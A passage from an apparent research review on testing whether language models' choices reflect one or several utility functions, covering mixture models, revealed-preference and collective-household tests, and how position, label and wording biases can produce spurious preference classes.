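Other economists have fitted real mixtures in which each component is a different theory of choice. They use the latent class methods already described, but the components differ in their formulas as well as their parameters. One mixture combines expected utility theory with Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which counts prizes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses extra weight and distorts the probabilities. If the reference point is fixed, each theory still assigns one number to every lottery, so this is a mixture of two utility functions over lotteries.

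Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, asked 158 people to make 60 choices each between lotteries. They let either theory generate any single choice, so the likelihood of each choice is

π × P(choice under expected utility) + (1 − π) × P(choice under prospect theory).

They estimated π at about 0.55. This is a share of choices, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the participants followed expected utility theory.

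In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) fitted a mixture over people instead of over single choices. In three experiments, two in Zurich and one in Beijing, 448 participants stated the certain amount of money each lottery was worth to them. Roughly 80% of the participants distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes. The other 20% treated probabilities almost linearly and behaved much like maximisers of expected value. The fitted model assigned nearly every participant to one type with a probability close to one. A mixture over single choices can't classify choices that confidently unless the theories make very different predictions about each one.

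In *Latent Process Heterogeneity in Discounting Behavior*, Coller, Harrison and Rutström (2012) studied choices between earlier and later payments. They describe their result as a split between people, with about half discounting exponentially, at a constant rate, and about half quasi-hyperbolically.

These weights measure different things. If a population contained the two types that Bruhin and colleagues found, and each person always followed one theory, a mixture over single choices fitted to the pooled answers would still have two components, but it would be wrong to conclude that individuals switch between theories. The same mistake is possible with a language model that follows different theories in different conversations. Two components may not even require two utility functions, because a single objective with a convex control cost can agree with expected utility when stakes are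 unlikely to pay out and depart from it when they are likely. Fitting that objective to the same data as a rival to the mixture would test this directly.

### Compromise and competing theories in language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a compromise. They gave language models stories in which a speaker has a private opinion, from one to five stars, of something a friend has made, such as a cake. The language model picked what the speaker would say from eight options, four adjectives and their negations. The fitted formula scores each remark by

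U = ω₁ × (information) + ω₂ × (kindness) + ω₃ × (how the speaker wants to come across),

and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. Murthy and colleagues call the weights mixture components, but the weights combine the goals inside one score, so this is a single-utility model.

Among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, those that reasoned before answering projected more concern for information and less for kindness than those that didn't. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), a small reasoning budget raised the balance the speaker aims to project by 0.23. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than they shifted people's. On held-out answers, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. Random parameters are a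 weak baseline, so this result shows that the weights help predict answers, but not that a compromise predicts them better than alternation between an honest speaker and a kind one.

The data could help with that comparison because the options include a middle one. In the original study with people, speakers who wanted to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake favoured indirect remarks such as "not amazing". A speaker who alternated between bluntness and flattery would sometimes call the cake terrible and sometimes call it amazing. A first check would be how often the models choose indirect remarks when told to balance both goals, although the third goal in the formula, coming across well, also favours such remarks.

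Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, compared theories of risky choice. They simulated 30 participants with each of nine language models, and each participant made 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, with prizes and losses of up to £12. They fitted expected value, expected utility, two versions of prospect theory, and a theory that values each option by how the language model had said its outcomes would feel. BIC favoured a version of prospect theory for eight of the nine models. No theory fitted the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, well.

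People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, while the winning fits for the language models gave ratios between 0.88 and 1.59. Most of the models chose the option with the higher expected value, and took the sure amount when the expected values were equal. Prospect theory came out best in the comparison because it could describe both behaviours.

Marks and Vollberg compared the theories without mixing them, so each theory had to explain all of a language model's choices. This comparison can't show whether a language model follows one rule on some choices and another on the rest. A mixture of expected value and a simple preference for sure amounts might do as well as prospect theory, and comparing the two on held-out gambles would be a fair test.

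One of their results does concern variation between units. For Kimi K2.5, when each simulated participant could see its own earlier answers, the theory based on reported feelings fit better than utility theories that used one set of parameters for all 30 participants, by 408 points of BIC. It did not fit better than prospect theory fitted to each participant separately, so differences in how the participants valued money could explain the advantage. Those differences may have come from earlier answers influencing later ones, so they don't show that the language model drew a utility function at the start of each run.

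When the language models in the same study rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses. This asymmetry largely disappeared when they chose between outcomes. The difference could come from separate utility functions for feelings and choices, but it could also come from comparison, since a choice always puts two options side by side. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano could compare outcomes while rating them, their ratings also lost most of the asymmetry. Marks and Vollberg therefore decline to conclude that ratings and choices draw on separate values.

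## Can choices be tested for several decision makers without assuming a form of utility?

Fitted mixtures depend on assumptions about noise, and a wrong assumption can make one utility function look like two. Revealed preference analysis, a method from economics, avoids most of those assumptions. It checks whether any utility function could have produced a given list of purchases. Economists have extended the check to households, where two or more people with different utility functions decide together.

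### One utility function and a list of purchases

Suppose a researcher twice gives a language model $10 to spend on hours of riding and kayaking, at different prices.

| Budget | Riding, per hour | Kayaking, per hour | Hours bought | Cost of the other budget's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | 4 riding, 2 kayaking | $8 |
| Second | $1 | $2 | 2 riding, 4 kayaking | $8 |

Under the first budget, the language model could have bought the second set of hours and had $2 left for more hours of either kind. If it always values extra hours, it must prefer the first set. By the same reasoning, its second purchase shows that it prefers the second set, so no utility function that always increases with hours can produce both purchases.

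Economists call one bundle of goods revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such choices links the two. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out a particular contradiction. If x is revealed preferred to y, the buyer must never choose y when x costs strictly less. Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good could have produced them. An equivalent condition is that there are utility numbers u and positive numbers λ, one of each per budget, such that

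u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × [ cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t ]

for every pair of budgets s and t. In the example, the inequalities are u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible.

Andrews (2026) emphasises in *Revealed Rationality* that GARP is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to explain a set of purchases. So if a language model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that the model isn't maximising a utility function. Many different utility functions will usually fit, and a model that alternates between two may by chance make purchases that a single one could explain.

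GARP either holds or fails, so researchers usually report a measure of how badly it fails, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They count an alternative as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and find the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example the index is 0.8, since each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget. This can be read as the buyer maximising utility but wasting up to 20% of the money, though Andrews notes that economists dispute such interpretations. The index can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that this coincidence has probability zero if prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions, the buyer spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and income.

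A high index means little if almost any behaviour would produce one. If the language model had picked a random point on each of the two budget lines, it would have contradicted itself only when it bought more than 3⅓ hours of the more expensive activity both times, which has a probability of 1/9. The test would miss random choice eight times out of nine. Bronars proposed this kind of power calculation in 1987. Adding budgets that cross each other makes the test stricter.

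### Households with two decision makers

A couple can violate GARP even if each partner has perfectly consistent preferences. Chiappori's collective model, from articles in 1988 and 1992, gives each member of a household a utility function and assumes that their decisions are efficient, meaning that no affordable alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. The household then maximises

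U₁ + μU₂,

where μ measures the second member's bargaining power. If μ never changes, this weighted sum is a single utility function, like the compromise between a patient and an impulsive self. But prices and incomes may change μ, and then no single function need explain the purchases.

The two budgets above fit this model if one member cares only about riding and the other only about kayaking. The rider controls $8 of the first budget and $2 of the second, and each member spends their share on as many hours as it allows. The contradiction comes from a shift in bargaining power, although neither member's tastes changed.

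Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what the collective model implies for spending data. They used the Slutsky matrix, which records how demand for each good responds to each price when the buyer receives just enough extra income to afford the old bundle. With xᵢ for the quantity of good i, pⱼ for the price of good j, and w for income, its entries are

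Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂w.

If one utility function governs spending, the matrix is symmetric, so a compensated rise in the price of tea changes coffee purchases by as much as the same rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. For a couple, a price change also affects purchases by shifting μ. Splitting the derivatives into these two effects gives

Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ,

where Σ is the symmetric matrix for a fixed μ, aᵢ is the effect of μ on purchases of good i, and bⱼ is the compensated effect of price j on μ. The second term is a matrix of rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same list b. A third household member would bring another bargaining weight and raise the possible rank to two. The rank therefore puts a lower bound on the number of decision makers, whatever their tastes.

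Browning and Chiappori applied these conditions to a series of Canadian surveys of household expenditure. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. A badly chosen formula for demand would probably have caused rejections for single people too, so it is unlikely to explain the rejection for couples. They also rejected income pooling, the prediction that a couple's spending depends on total income and not on which partner receives it. They did not reject the weaker conditions of the collective model for the same couples. Their method still required a formula for demand to estimate the Slutsky matrix, and a symmetry test of the collective model needs at least five goods. With fewer goods the test can't fail, because adding a suitable rank-one term to some symmetric matrix will always reproduce the household's Slutsky matrix.

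### A test from prices and quantities alone

In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) derived conditions like GARP that require no formula for utility, only prices and the household's total purchases. The analyst doesn't need to know who consumed what or which goods the members shared. The conditions also allow members to benefit from each other's consumption.

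Their 2005 working paper gives an example of purchases that no efficient couple could make. The table adapts this example to hours of riding, kayaking and birdwatching.

| Budget | Prices | Hours bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other two bundles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 45 | 43 |
| Second | 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 8 | 45 | 43 |
| Third | 1, 5, 2 | 1, 8, 2 | 45 | 43 |

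The couple could have afforded the second bundle in the first budget, so at least one partner must prefer the first bundle. They could have afforded the first bundle in the second budget, so at least one must prefer the second. The partners therefore disagree about these two bundles, and the same holds for the other pairs, so their rankings of the three bundles must be opposites, with the same bundle in the middle of both. When the couple bought that middle bundle, they could have bought the other two together for 43 and had 2 left over. Each partner would then have had at least everything in the bundle he or she ranked first. Buying the middle bundle was therefore inefficient, so no two utility functions and no bargaining weights can explain the three purchases.

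Cherchye and colleagues prove that choices can rule out a two-member household only if they cover at least three goods and three budgets. With two goods, any choices fit a household in which one member cares only about the first good and the other only about the second, as in the riding and kayaking example. With two budgets, any choices fit a household in which each member is the sole consumer in one of them. A supplement to the 2007 article extends the test's conditions to households of any size.

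The test is sometimes inconclusive. Cherchye and colleagues give one condition that every efficient couple must meet and a stricter one that guarantees an efficient couple could have made the purchases. They construct an example with seven budgets that meets the first condition, although no such couple could have produced it. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of budgets, because the analyst has to consider the ways of attributing each revealed preference to one member or both. Their upper limit is of the order of 3 to the power of T² for T budgets, which is about 20,000 for three budgets and 850 billion for five.

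The stricter condition rests on a "situation-dependent dictatorship", in which one member decides alone in each situation. Such a household can't be distinguished from a person who switches between two utility functions. The collective model therefore covers both compromise and alternation, and a data set that passes doesn't show which occurred.

### How many rankings explain any choices at all?

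If each choice may follow any of several rankings, a large enough set of rankings can explain any pattern of choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler showed in 2002 that n − 1 rankings are always enough for n options, provided that the chooser picks one option from each menu.

To prove this, let y be an option that the chooser does not pick when all n options are available. Each of the other n − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and y second. If the chooser picks some option other than y from a menu, the ranking that puts that option first explains the choice. If the chooser picks y, at least one option is missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing option first ranks y above everything else on the menu.

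With three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice from the three pairs and the full menu. One ranking can explain six of them, and two rankings can explain all 24. So if a language model's choices among three options require two rankings, that shows only that one is not enough. Finding that three rankings explain its choices among 50 options, over a large collection of menus, would be more informative, because it can take up to 49 rankings to explain choices among 50 options.

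When each question offers two options, any ranking and its reverse can together explain every possible set of answers, because one of the two agrees with each answer. The number of rankings needed to explain the majority answers in most language-model studies therefore never exceeds two, even if a coin flip decided every answer. A mixture of rankings can still fail to fit pair data because it draws the ranking without regard to the question. The triangle inequality follows from this restriction.

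Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How Many Types Are There?*, looked for the smallest number of preference types that would perfectly explain a set of consumer purchases, with each type satisfying GARP. Four or five types explained a data set of 500 observations. If every two purchases in a set of five contradict each other, explaining them takes at least five types. Sorting all the purchases in the data into consistent groups gives an upper bound, which is the number of groups.

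A small count is meaningful only if random purchases from the same budgets would need many more types. With budgets like the two in the first example, random buyers rarely contradict each other, so a few types are always enough. The count also doesn't allow for error. One careless purchase can add a type, so the count tends to rise as an analyst samples more answers from a noisy language model. Relaxing the test with an efficiency index below 1 helps, but the analyst then has to justify another threshold.

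### Budget tests on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains: risk, time, sharing money with another person, and food. According to Andrews, the average efficiency index exceeded 0.997 in every domain, higher than for people facing comparable tasks. The scores hardly changed with the randomness of sampling or the age and gender in the prompt, but they depended on how the prompt described the choice.

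Very simple behaviour could produce these scores. A language model that always spends half its budget on each good has an index of 1, because it maximises the product of the two quantities. One that spends everything on the cheaper good also scores 1. Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues' tasks had two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, any purchases could have come from a two-member household, so their data couldn't test the collective model even with more budgets.

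The same limit applies to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which repeated the risk and sharing tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models. In each of 25 rounds, each language model split 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, or between itself and another participant.

Other work has found less consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. In a 2025 study that Andrews cites, Wen found that telling a language model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. If choices under one persona contradict each other, a switch to another stable utility function can't explain the contradiction. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions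 because there is no clear reason for answers given in different roles to agree. This makes sense for measuring consistency, but it removes one of the most likely sources of several utility functions. To detect them, an analyst should test the choices within each role first, then test the pooled choices from all roles.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) reports the broadest test. Seror gave 39 language models available in October 2024 five moral statements, such as that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. The models rated their agreement from 0 to 5. After one unconstrained round, each model faced 160 rounds in which it chose one of 100 complete sets of answers. Each round started from an extreme, such as 0 for every statement, and allowed the answers to move away from it by a total of 12 points, with movement on one statement counting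 double. This constraint works like a budget, so Seror could apply a version of GARP.

The efficiency indices were low, and the highest was 0.417, for an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its choices looked consistent only after ignoring every alternative that cost more than about 42% of the budget. Part of the shortfall comes from the design, because a random list of 100 sets may leave out the one a consistent chooser would want. Seror therefore compared each language model with 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of their simulated choosers. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have done so.

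Some of these models chose with more structure than chance, but that does not show that any of them has one stable utility function. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did not pass, while a one-billion-parameter Llama did, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence in pairwise choices rose with scale. Two of Seror's entries appear to be the same model, Mixtral 8x22B, reached through different providers. Random choosers matched or beat one of them 4.9% of the time and the other 47.8%, so a language model's place in the list may be partly luck. Passing the test rules out only random choice, and Seror did not check whether two utility functions would explain a language model's answers better than one.

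Seror counted types across models with a procedure close to Crawford and Pendakur's. He drew 20 rounds from each of the seven models that passed, found the largest group of models whose combined choices satisfied GARP at an efficiency level of 0.333, removed that group, and repeated the search on the rest. Across 500 such draws, two given models landed in the same group between 24% and 48% of the time. Seror concludes that the models share a core moral structure and differ by degrees. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often two samples of 20 rounds from the same model would land in the same group. If that figure were also around 40%, these results would not be evidence that the models differ.

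To test for several utility functions within one language model, an analyst could apply this method to conversations instead of models. The analyst would collect perhaps 20 budget choices in each conversation, sort the conversations into consistent groups, and compare the number of groups with the numbers for random choices and for a simulated chooser with one noisy utility function.

Economists have also begun to test how language models choose from menus of options. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose among Apple Watches, 2,000 times per menu. DeepSeek's choice rates came closer than GPT-6 Luna's to rates that some probability distribution over rankings of the watches could produce.

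No one seems to have run a collective test on an AI system yet. It would need at least three goods, and budgets that cross often enough for random choices to fail the two-member test. Evidence for two decision makers would then require choices that violate the conditions for one utility function by more than sampling noise explains, but satisfy the conditions for two. Noise is a serious obstacle because every purchase counts as deliberate under the conditions of Cherchye and colleagues, whereas a language model may divide the same budget differently each time it answers. Researchers could first try the test on a language model whose preferences they had set themselves. Buchanan and Foster did this for a single utility function, training an open-source model to two known levels of risk aversion and recovering both from its choices. Training a model on the purchases of a simulated couple with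 shifting bargaining power would show whether the collective test can detect two utility functions when they are known to exist.

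## Can question order, labels and wording create classes that are not there?

A language model that favours whichever option comes first can look as if it has two utility functions when it has one. Pooling answers from both orders stops this bias from favouring any particular option, but the pooled win rates are distorted. A mixture model may fit these distorted rates better than a single set of scores does.

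### One utility function with a position bias

Suppose a language model assigns utility 4 to a horse, 2 to a kayak and 0 to a parrot, and adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first. If the better option in a pair has a utility d higher than the other, the model chooses it with probability σ(d + 3) when it comes first and σ(d − 3) when it comes second. An analyst who asks equally often in both orders sees the average of these two probabilities.

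| Score gap | Win rate when first | Win rate when second | Pooled win rate | Log-odds of the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.551 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.731 | 0.865 | 1.86 |

Under a Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up along a ranking. Here the pooled log-odds are 0.54 for both the horse against the kayak and the kayak against the parrot. These sum to 1.07, but the pooled log-odds for the horse against the parrot are 1.86. Pooling shrinks small gaps the most, because position decides most answers about a close pair, and those answers cancel out when the two orders are combined.

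The best single Bradley–Terry fit predicts win rates of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82 for the three pairs, but the pooled rates are 0.63, 0.63 and 0.87. An equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry components matches all three exactly. In both components the horse scores 0.93 and the parrot −0.93, but the kayak scores 1.61 in one and −1.61 in the other. An analyst would wrongly report that the language model sometimes likes the kayak best and sometimes least, when it always ranks the kayak in the middle. BIC favours this mixture from about 170 answers per pair, counting only the one extra dimension. In the earlier example with the wrong noise distribution, it took about 14,000.

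The analyst would not detect this by testing for strong stochastic transitivity, because the pooled win rate still rises with the gap. For the same reason, a constant position bias can't explain the violations of strong transitivity that Chawla and colleagues report.

A bias that differs from pair to pair can produce such violations. Suppose the bias is 5 logits when the question is about the horse and the parrot, and zero for the other two pairs. The horse then beats the kayak 88% of the time and the kayak beats the parrot 88% of the time, but the horse beats the parrot only 63% of the time. These rates violate strong and moderate transitivity. They also violate the triangle inequality, because the rates at which the horse beats the kayak, the kayak beats the parrot and the parrot beats the horse sum to 2.13, above the limit of 2. We would therefore reject every mixture of rankings, as well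 as the single utility function that produced the rates.

Weak transitivity holds under any position bias if both orders occur equally often. If the horse scores higher than the parrot, its win rate pooled over both orders stays above one half. A majority cycle in balanced data is therefore stronger evidence against one utility function than a violation of strong transitivity is.

### How large the effects are

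Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured order effects in 30 language models. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). The 960 prompts combined these three sums with ten time horizons, eight framings, two label styles (a/b and x/y) and both orders of the options. Order stability is the share of questions that a model answered the same way in both orders.

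| Time horizon in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With horizons of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always picked whichever option came first. Its stability, the share of answers that stayed the same when the options were swapped, was 0% to 6%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Its pooled rate of choosing the later payment was 47% to 53%, which an analyst could mistake for indifference or for two opposed utility functions. Changing the labels hardly affected this model, though it did affect several others at these horizons.

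The bias can also favour the second option. With no horizon in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 100% and 23%. Sonnet's figures correspond to a bias of about 2.2 logits towards the second option and a gap of about 0.6 logits in favour of waiting. This conversion is rough because the percentages count different prompts, not repeated answers to one prompt. The 3-logit bias in the invented example is therefore large but plausible.

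The size of the bias also depends on the options. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined language models that choose between two texts, such as product descriptions. Across 27 runs, the share of answers that picked the first text ranged from 0.109 for GPT-3.5 to 0.923 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. Its own descriptions did worse than the others by 0.195 in the raw win rates, but better by 0.019 among comparisons that Llama decided the same way in both orders. Position bias had created most of Llama's apparent preference against its own descriptions, even though the researchers had used both orders.

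Averages can hide the effects of option order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested one model on every question of a social-bias test in all three rotations of the answer options, one of which was "unknown". Using a single rotation changed the overall rate of abstaining by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining when the options moved. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found negligible position effects in 36,977 choices among ten options (Cramér's V of at most 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1). That figure pools 17 language models, so some models' bias towards early options may have cancelled other models' bias towards late ones.

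Position is hard to separate from labels, because the first option is usually also option A. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting findings: one group found that a preference for particular label tokens outweighs any preference for position, another found a lean towards "A" in 43 models even with random option order, and others report a lean towards the last option. The review concludes that researchers agree on the size of the bias but not its direction. Telling a language model that the order is random or asking it to reason first does not remove the bias.

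Wording can change the utilities themselves. Buchanan and Foster described the same kind of portfolio choices in three formats and fitted a quadratic utility function to each. For Qwen 3 14B, the risk-aversion parameter β was 0.0033 in the baseline format, 0.0039 in a compact table and 0.0021 in neutral sentences. The function explained 92% to 95% of the variance in each format. Qwen might choose between a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation and one with a 7% return and a 10% standard deviation. Ignoring position bias, the fits imply that it picks the riskier one 67% of the time when sentences describe the portfolios and 46% of the time when a table does. A mixture model fitted to the pooled answers could find two attitudes to risk that only reflect the formats. For Gemma 4 31B, β was almost the same in the baseline format and the table (0.0045 and 0.0044).

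Wordings that change only the noise can also create classes. Suppose the horse's utility is 1 above the kayak's and the kayak's is 1 above the parrot's, but one wording triples every gap and another, used equally often, cuts it to a third. In the pooled data, the horse beats the kayak 0.77 of the time, the kayak beats the parrot 0.77 of the time, and the horse beats the parrot 0.83 of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two rates predicts 0.92 for the third. A two-component mixture fits all three exactly, but both components rank the options the same way, so an analyst should compare the rankings of fitted components before describing them as different values.

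Some tests of wording effects also change the options. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked language models 23 general questions, such as whether sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable, in ten paraphrases each. It then posed concrete versions, such as an autonomous car that can swerve away from five pedestrians. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

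Wording alone does not explain these differences. In one variant the car would hit two people instead of one, and a single utility function can favour swerving in only one of the two cases. Some of the difference is also due to chance. If a language model chose each of two answers half the time, the share choosing a given answer would differ by about 0.18 on average between two samples of ten.

### The dispute over order and framing in *Utility Engineering*

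Mazeika and colleagues defended averaging over both orders in an appendix. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. They interpret always answering "A" as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow it, much as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. On a sample of pairs without a clear preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Their utility models also predicted held-out choices much better after averaging.

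The example with the car shows that an order effect can coexist with a sensible preference, but not that the language model is indifferent when position decides the answer. In the invented example, the model usually picks whichever option comes first: 99% of the time when that is the horse and 73% when it is the kayak. Without the order bias, it would choose the horse 88% of the time. Averaging over the two orders would improve predictions here too, because it recovers which option has the higher score. The better accuracy therefore fits both indifference and a preference hidden by the order bias.

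Token probabilities could show whether a model answers "A" because it is indifferent or because a bias adds to a real preference. If "A" stands for indifference, its probability should stay about the same as the money rises from $2,000 to $4,000. If a bias adds to a real preference, the probability should move steadily with the amount. Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered most when two portfolios were close in utility, which gives the indifference explanation some support. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 count against applying it generally. With a horizon of one to five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, and raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 barely changed the order effect. If the model had been indifferent between the payments, making one of them five times as large should have given it a preference.

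A commenter on an online discussion of the paper reran some of the experiments with the released code and raised a different objection. One question asked GPT-4o mini to choose between saving one person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. With the money as option B, it chose the money with probability 68%. With the order reversed, it chose to save the person with probability 99.999%. If these figures are right and the position bias is constant, the gap in favour of the person is about 5.4 logits, whereas the 66% rate of choosing the person, pooled over both orders, implies a gap of 0.7.

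The figures were unstable. When Mazeika tried the same question, he got a probability above 95% for saving the person. The commenter then repeated it and sometimes got a split of about 60 to 40 in favour of the money, and sometimes about 90 to 10 in favour of the person. Mazeika also pointed out that nearly all the sums of money were at the bottom of the fitted rankings. The commenter agreed, and said the $30 question was only meant to introduce a broader point about how the language model interprets the prompt.

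In the original prompt, the language model chooses which of two observations about the world it would prefer. The commenter suspected that GPT-4o mini was comparing two pieces of news, without assuming that choosing the money would let the person die. In a new template, the commenter added what would not happen to each option, so the money option included the person's death. GPT-4o mini then saved the person with probability above 99.9% in both orders. The commenter also used the new template to rerun the exchange-rate experiments, which estimate how many lives of one group a language model treats as equal to one life of another. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. The commenter concluded that the utilities are coherent within one framing and may keep some of their order across framings, but that their magnitudes do not carry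 over.

Mazeika replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world relative to a baseline, so a template that rules out one outcome describes different states and need not give the same utilities. He said that similar phrasings gave very similar results. He also agreed that a language model does not have a single utility function, because letting it reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. The commenter answered that the published claim about the value of lives in different countries sounds alarming only if the question is about a trade-off, which is how the new template reads. They did not reach agreement.

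The two sides' results are compatible. The robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues correlate mean utilities across wordings, and a correlation stays the same if a new wording halves every gap between utilities. The utilities could therefore correlate highly across wordings while the exchange rates move towards one. Mazeika's objection is fair, because a test of wording has to hold the options fixed. But if the two templates do describe different options, the original exchange rates do not measure what a language model would give up in a trade-off. Either way, an analyst who pooled answers from both templates might find two classes that correspond to the two ways of asking.

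### Remedies and what they leave untested

Zhou and Ackerman asked about every pair in both orders, a design called counterbalancing, and then checked whether saving more members of a group always received a higher utility. The rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998, so the fits put such options in the right order. But position bias of constant size would leave the order intact and distort only the gaps between utilities. The check therefore can't detect this distortion, which is the kind that favours a mixture.

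A position term addresses the distortion directly. The analyst keeps the two orders separate and fits

log-odds of the first option, i, over the second, j = u(i) − u(j) + b,

where b is the advantage of coming first. The example then needs only three free numbers (two gaps and b) to match all six win rates, one for each pair in each order. It gains about 0.27 nats per answer over the single utility without the term, while the mixture gains 0.006. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) includes such a term and lets it vary with the prompt. *Who can we trust?* (2026) instead corrects the choice probabilities for position bias before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. A correction that merely averaged the two probabilities would give 0.631 for the horse against the kayak, and the log-odds would still not add up.

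A position term assumes that b is the same for every pair, which the results from Llama and the Qwen models contradict. If every pair is shown in both orders, an analyst can give each pair its own b. With 50 options, there are 2,450 win rates to fit with 1,225 position terms and 49 free scores, which leaves 1,176 degrees of freedom for testing a single utility function. The method fails when position alone determines the answers, because they then contain no information about utilities. Reusens and colleagues found this with Llama 3.2 3B, which always chose the first hotel room.

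Another option is to analyse each prompt and order separately, as Chawla and colleagues did when they recomputed intransitivity within a fixed prompt and order. If a mixture still wins within every cell, pooling different conditions did not cause that result. But each cell has fewer answers, and position bias remains within it. Suppose all the questions list the options in reverse alphabetical order, with the scores and the bias of 3 logits from the example. The parrot then beats the kayak, the kayak beats the horse and the horse beats the parrot, each 73% of the time. One utility function has produced a majority cycle whose three win rates sum to 2.19. Pooling the two orders removes the cycle, so a cycle that appears only within one order points to position bias.

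Random labels have a similar limitation. They stop a preference for the letter A from favouring the same option every time. But if a language model adds 3 logits to one of the two labels and the labels swap at random, the pooled win rates are exactly those in the table for position bias. Researchers who use random labels, as Chawla and colleagues did, therefore need to record which label each option had and include it in the statistical model. They also need to vary labels and positions independently, since otherwise a preference for "A" cannot be distinguished from a preference for the first position.

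After fitting a mixture, an analyst can check whether the class probabilities depend on the prompt. In the example, the component that scores the kayak highest has an average probability of 0.73 when the kayak comes first and 0.27 when it comes second, across the two pairs that include it. If the two utility functions were equally common and unrelated to position, both figures would be 0.5.

The check has to use the position of each option. In alphabetical order, the kayak comes second against the horse and first against the parrot. Reverse alphabetical order swaps these positions, so the average probability is 0.5 in both orders. An analyst who compared only these averages would find no connection between order and class and might conclude that the classes were real. The check for wording is simpler. If one component produces most of the answers to one wording, the recorded wording can replace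 the latent class.

A link between class and position does not rule out several utility functions, since a language model can have several and also be influenced by position. To test for them, the analyst can add the same order, label and wording terms to the single-utility model and to the mixture, then compare how well the two predict held-out answers. In the example, a single utility function with a position term matches every win rate, so a second component could not improve the fit to those rates.

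## What have mixtures fitted to language-model choices found?

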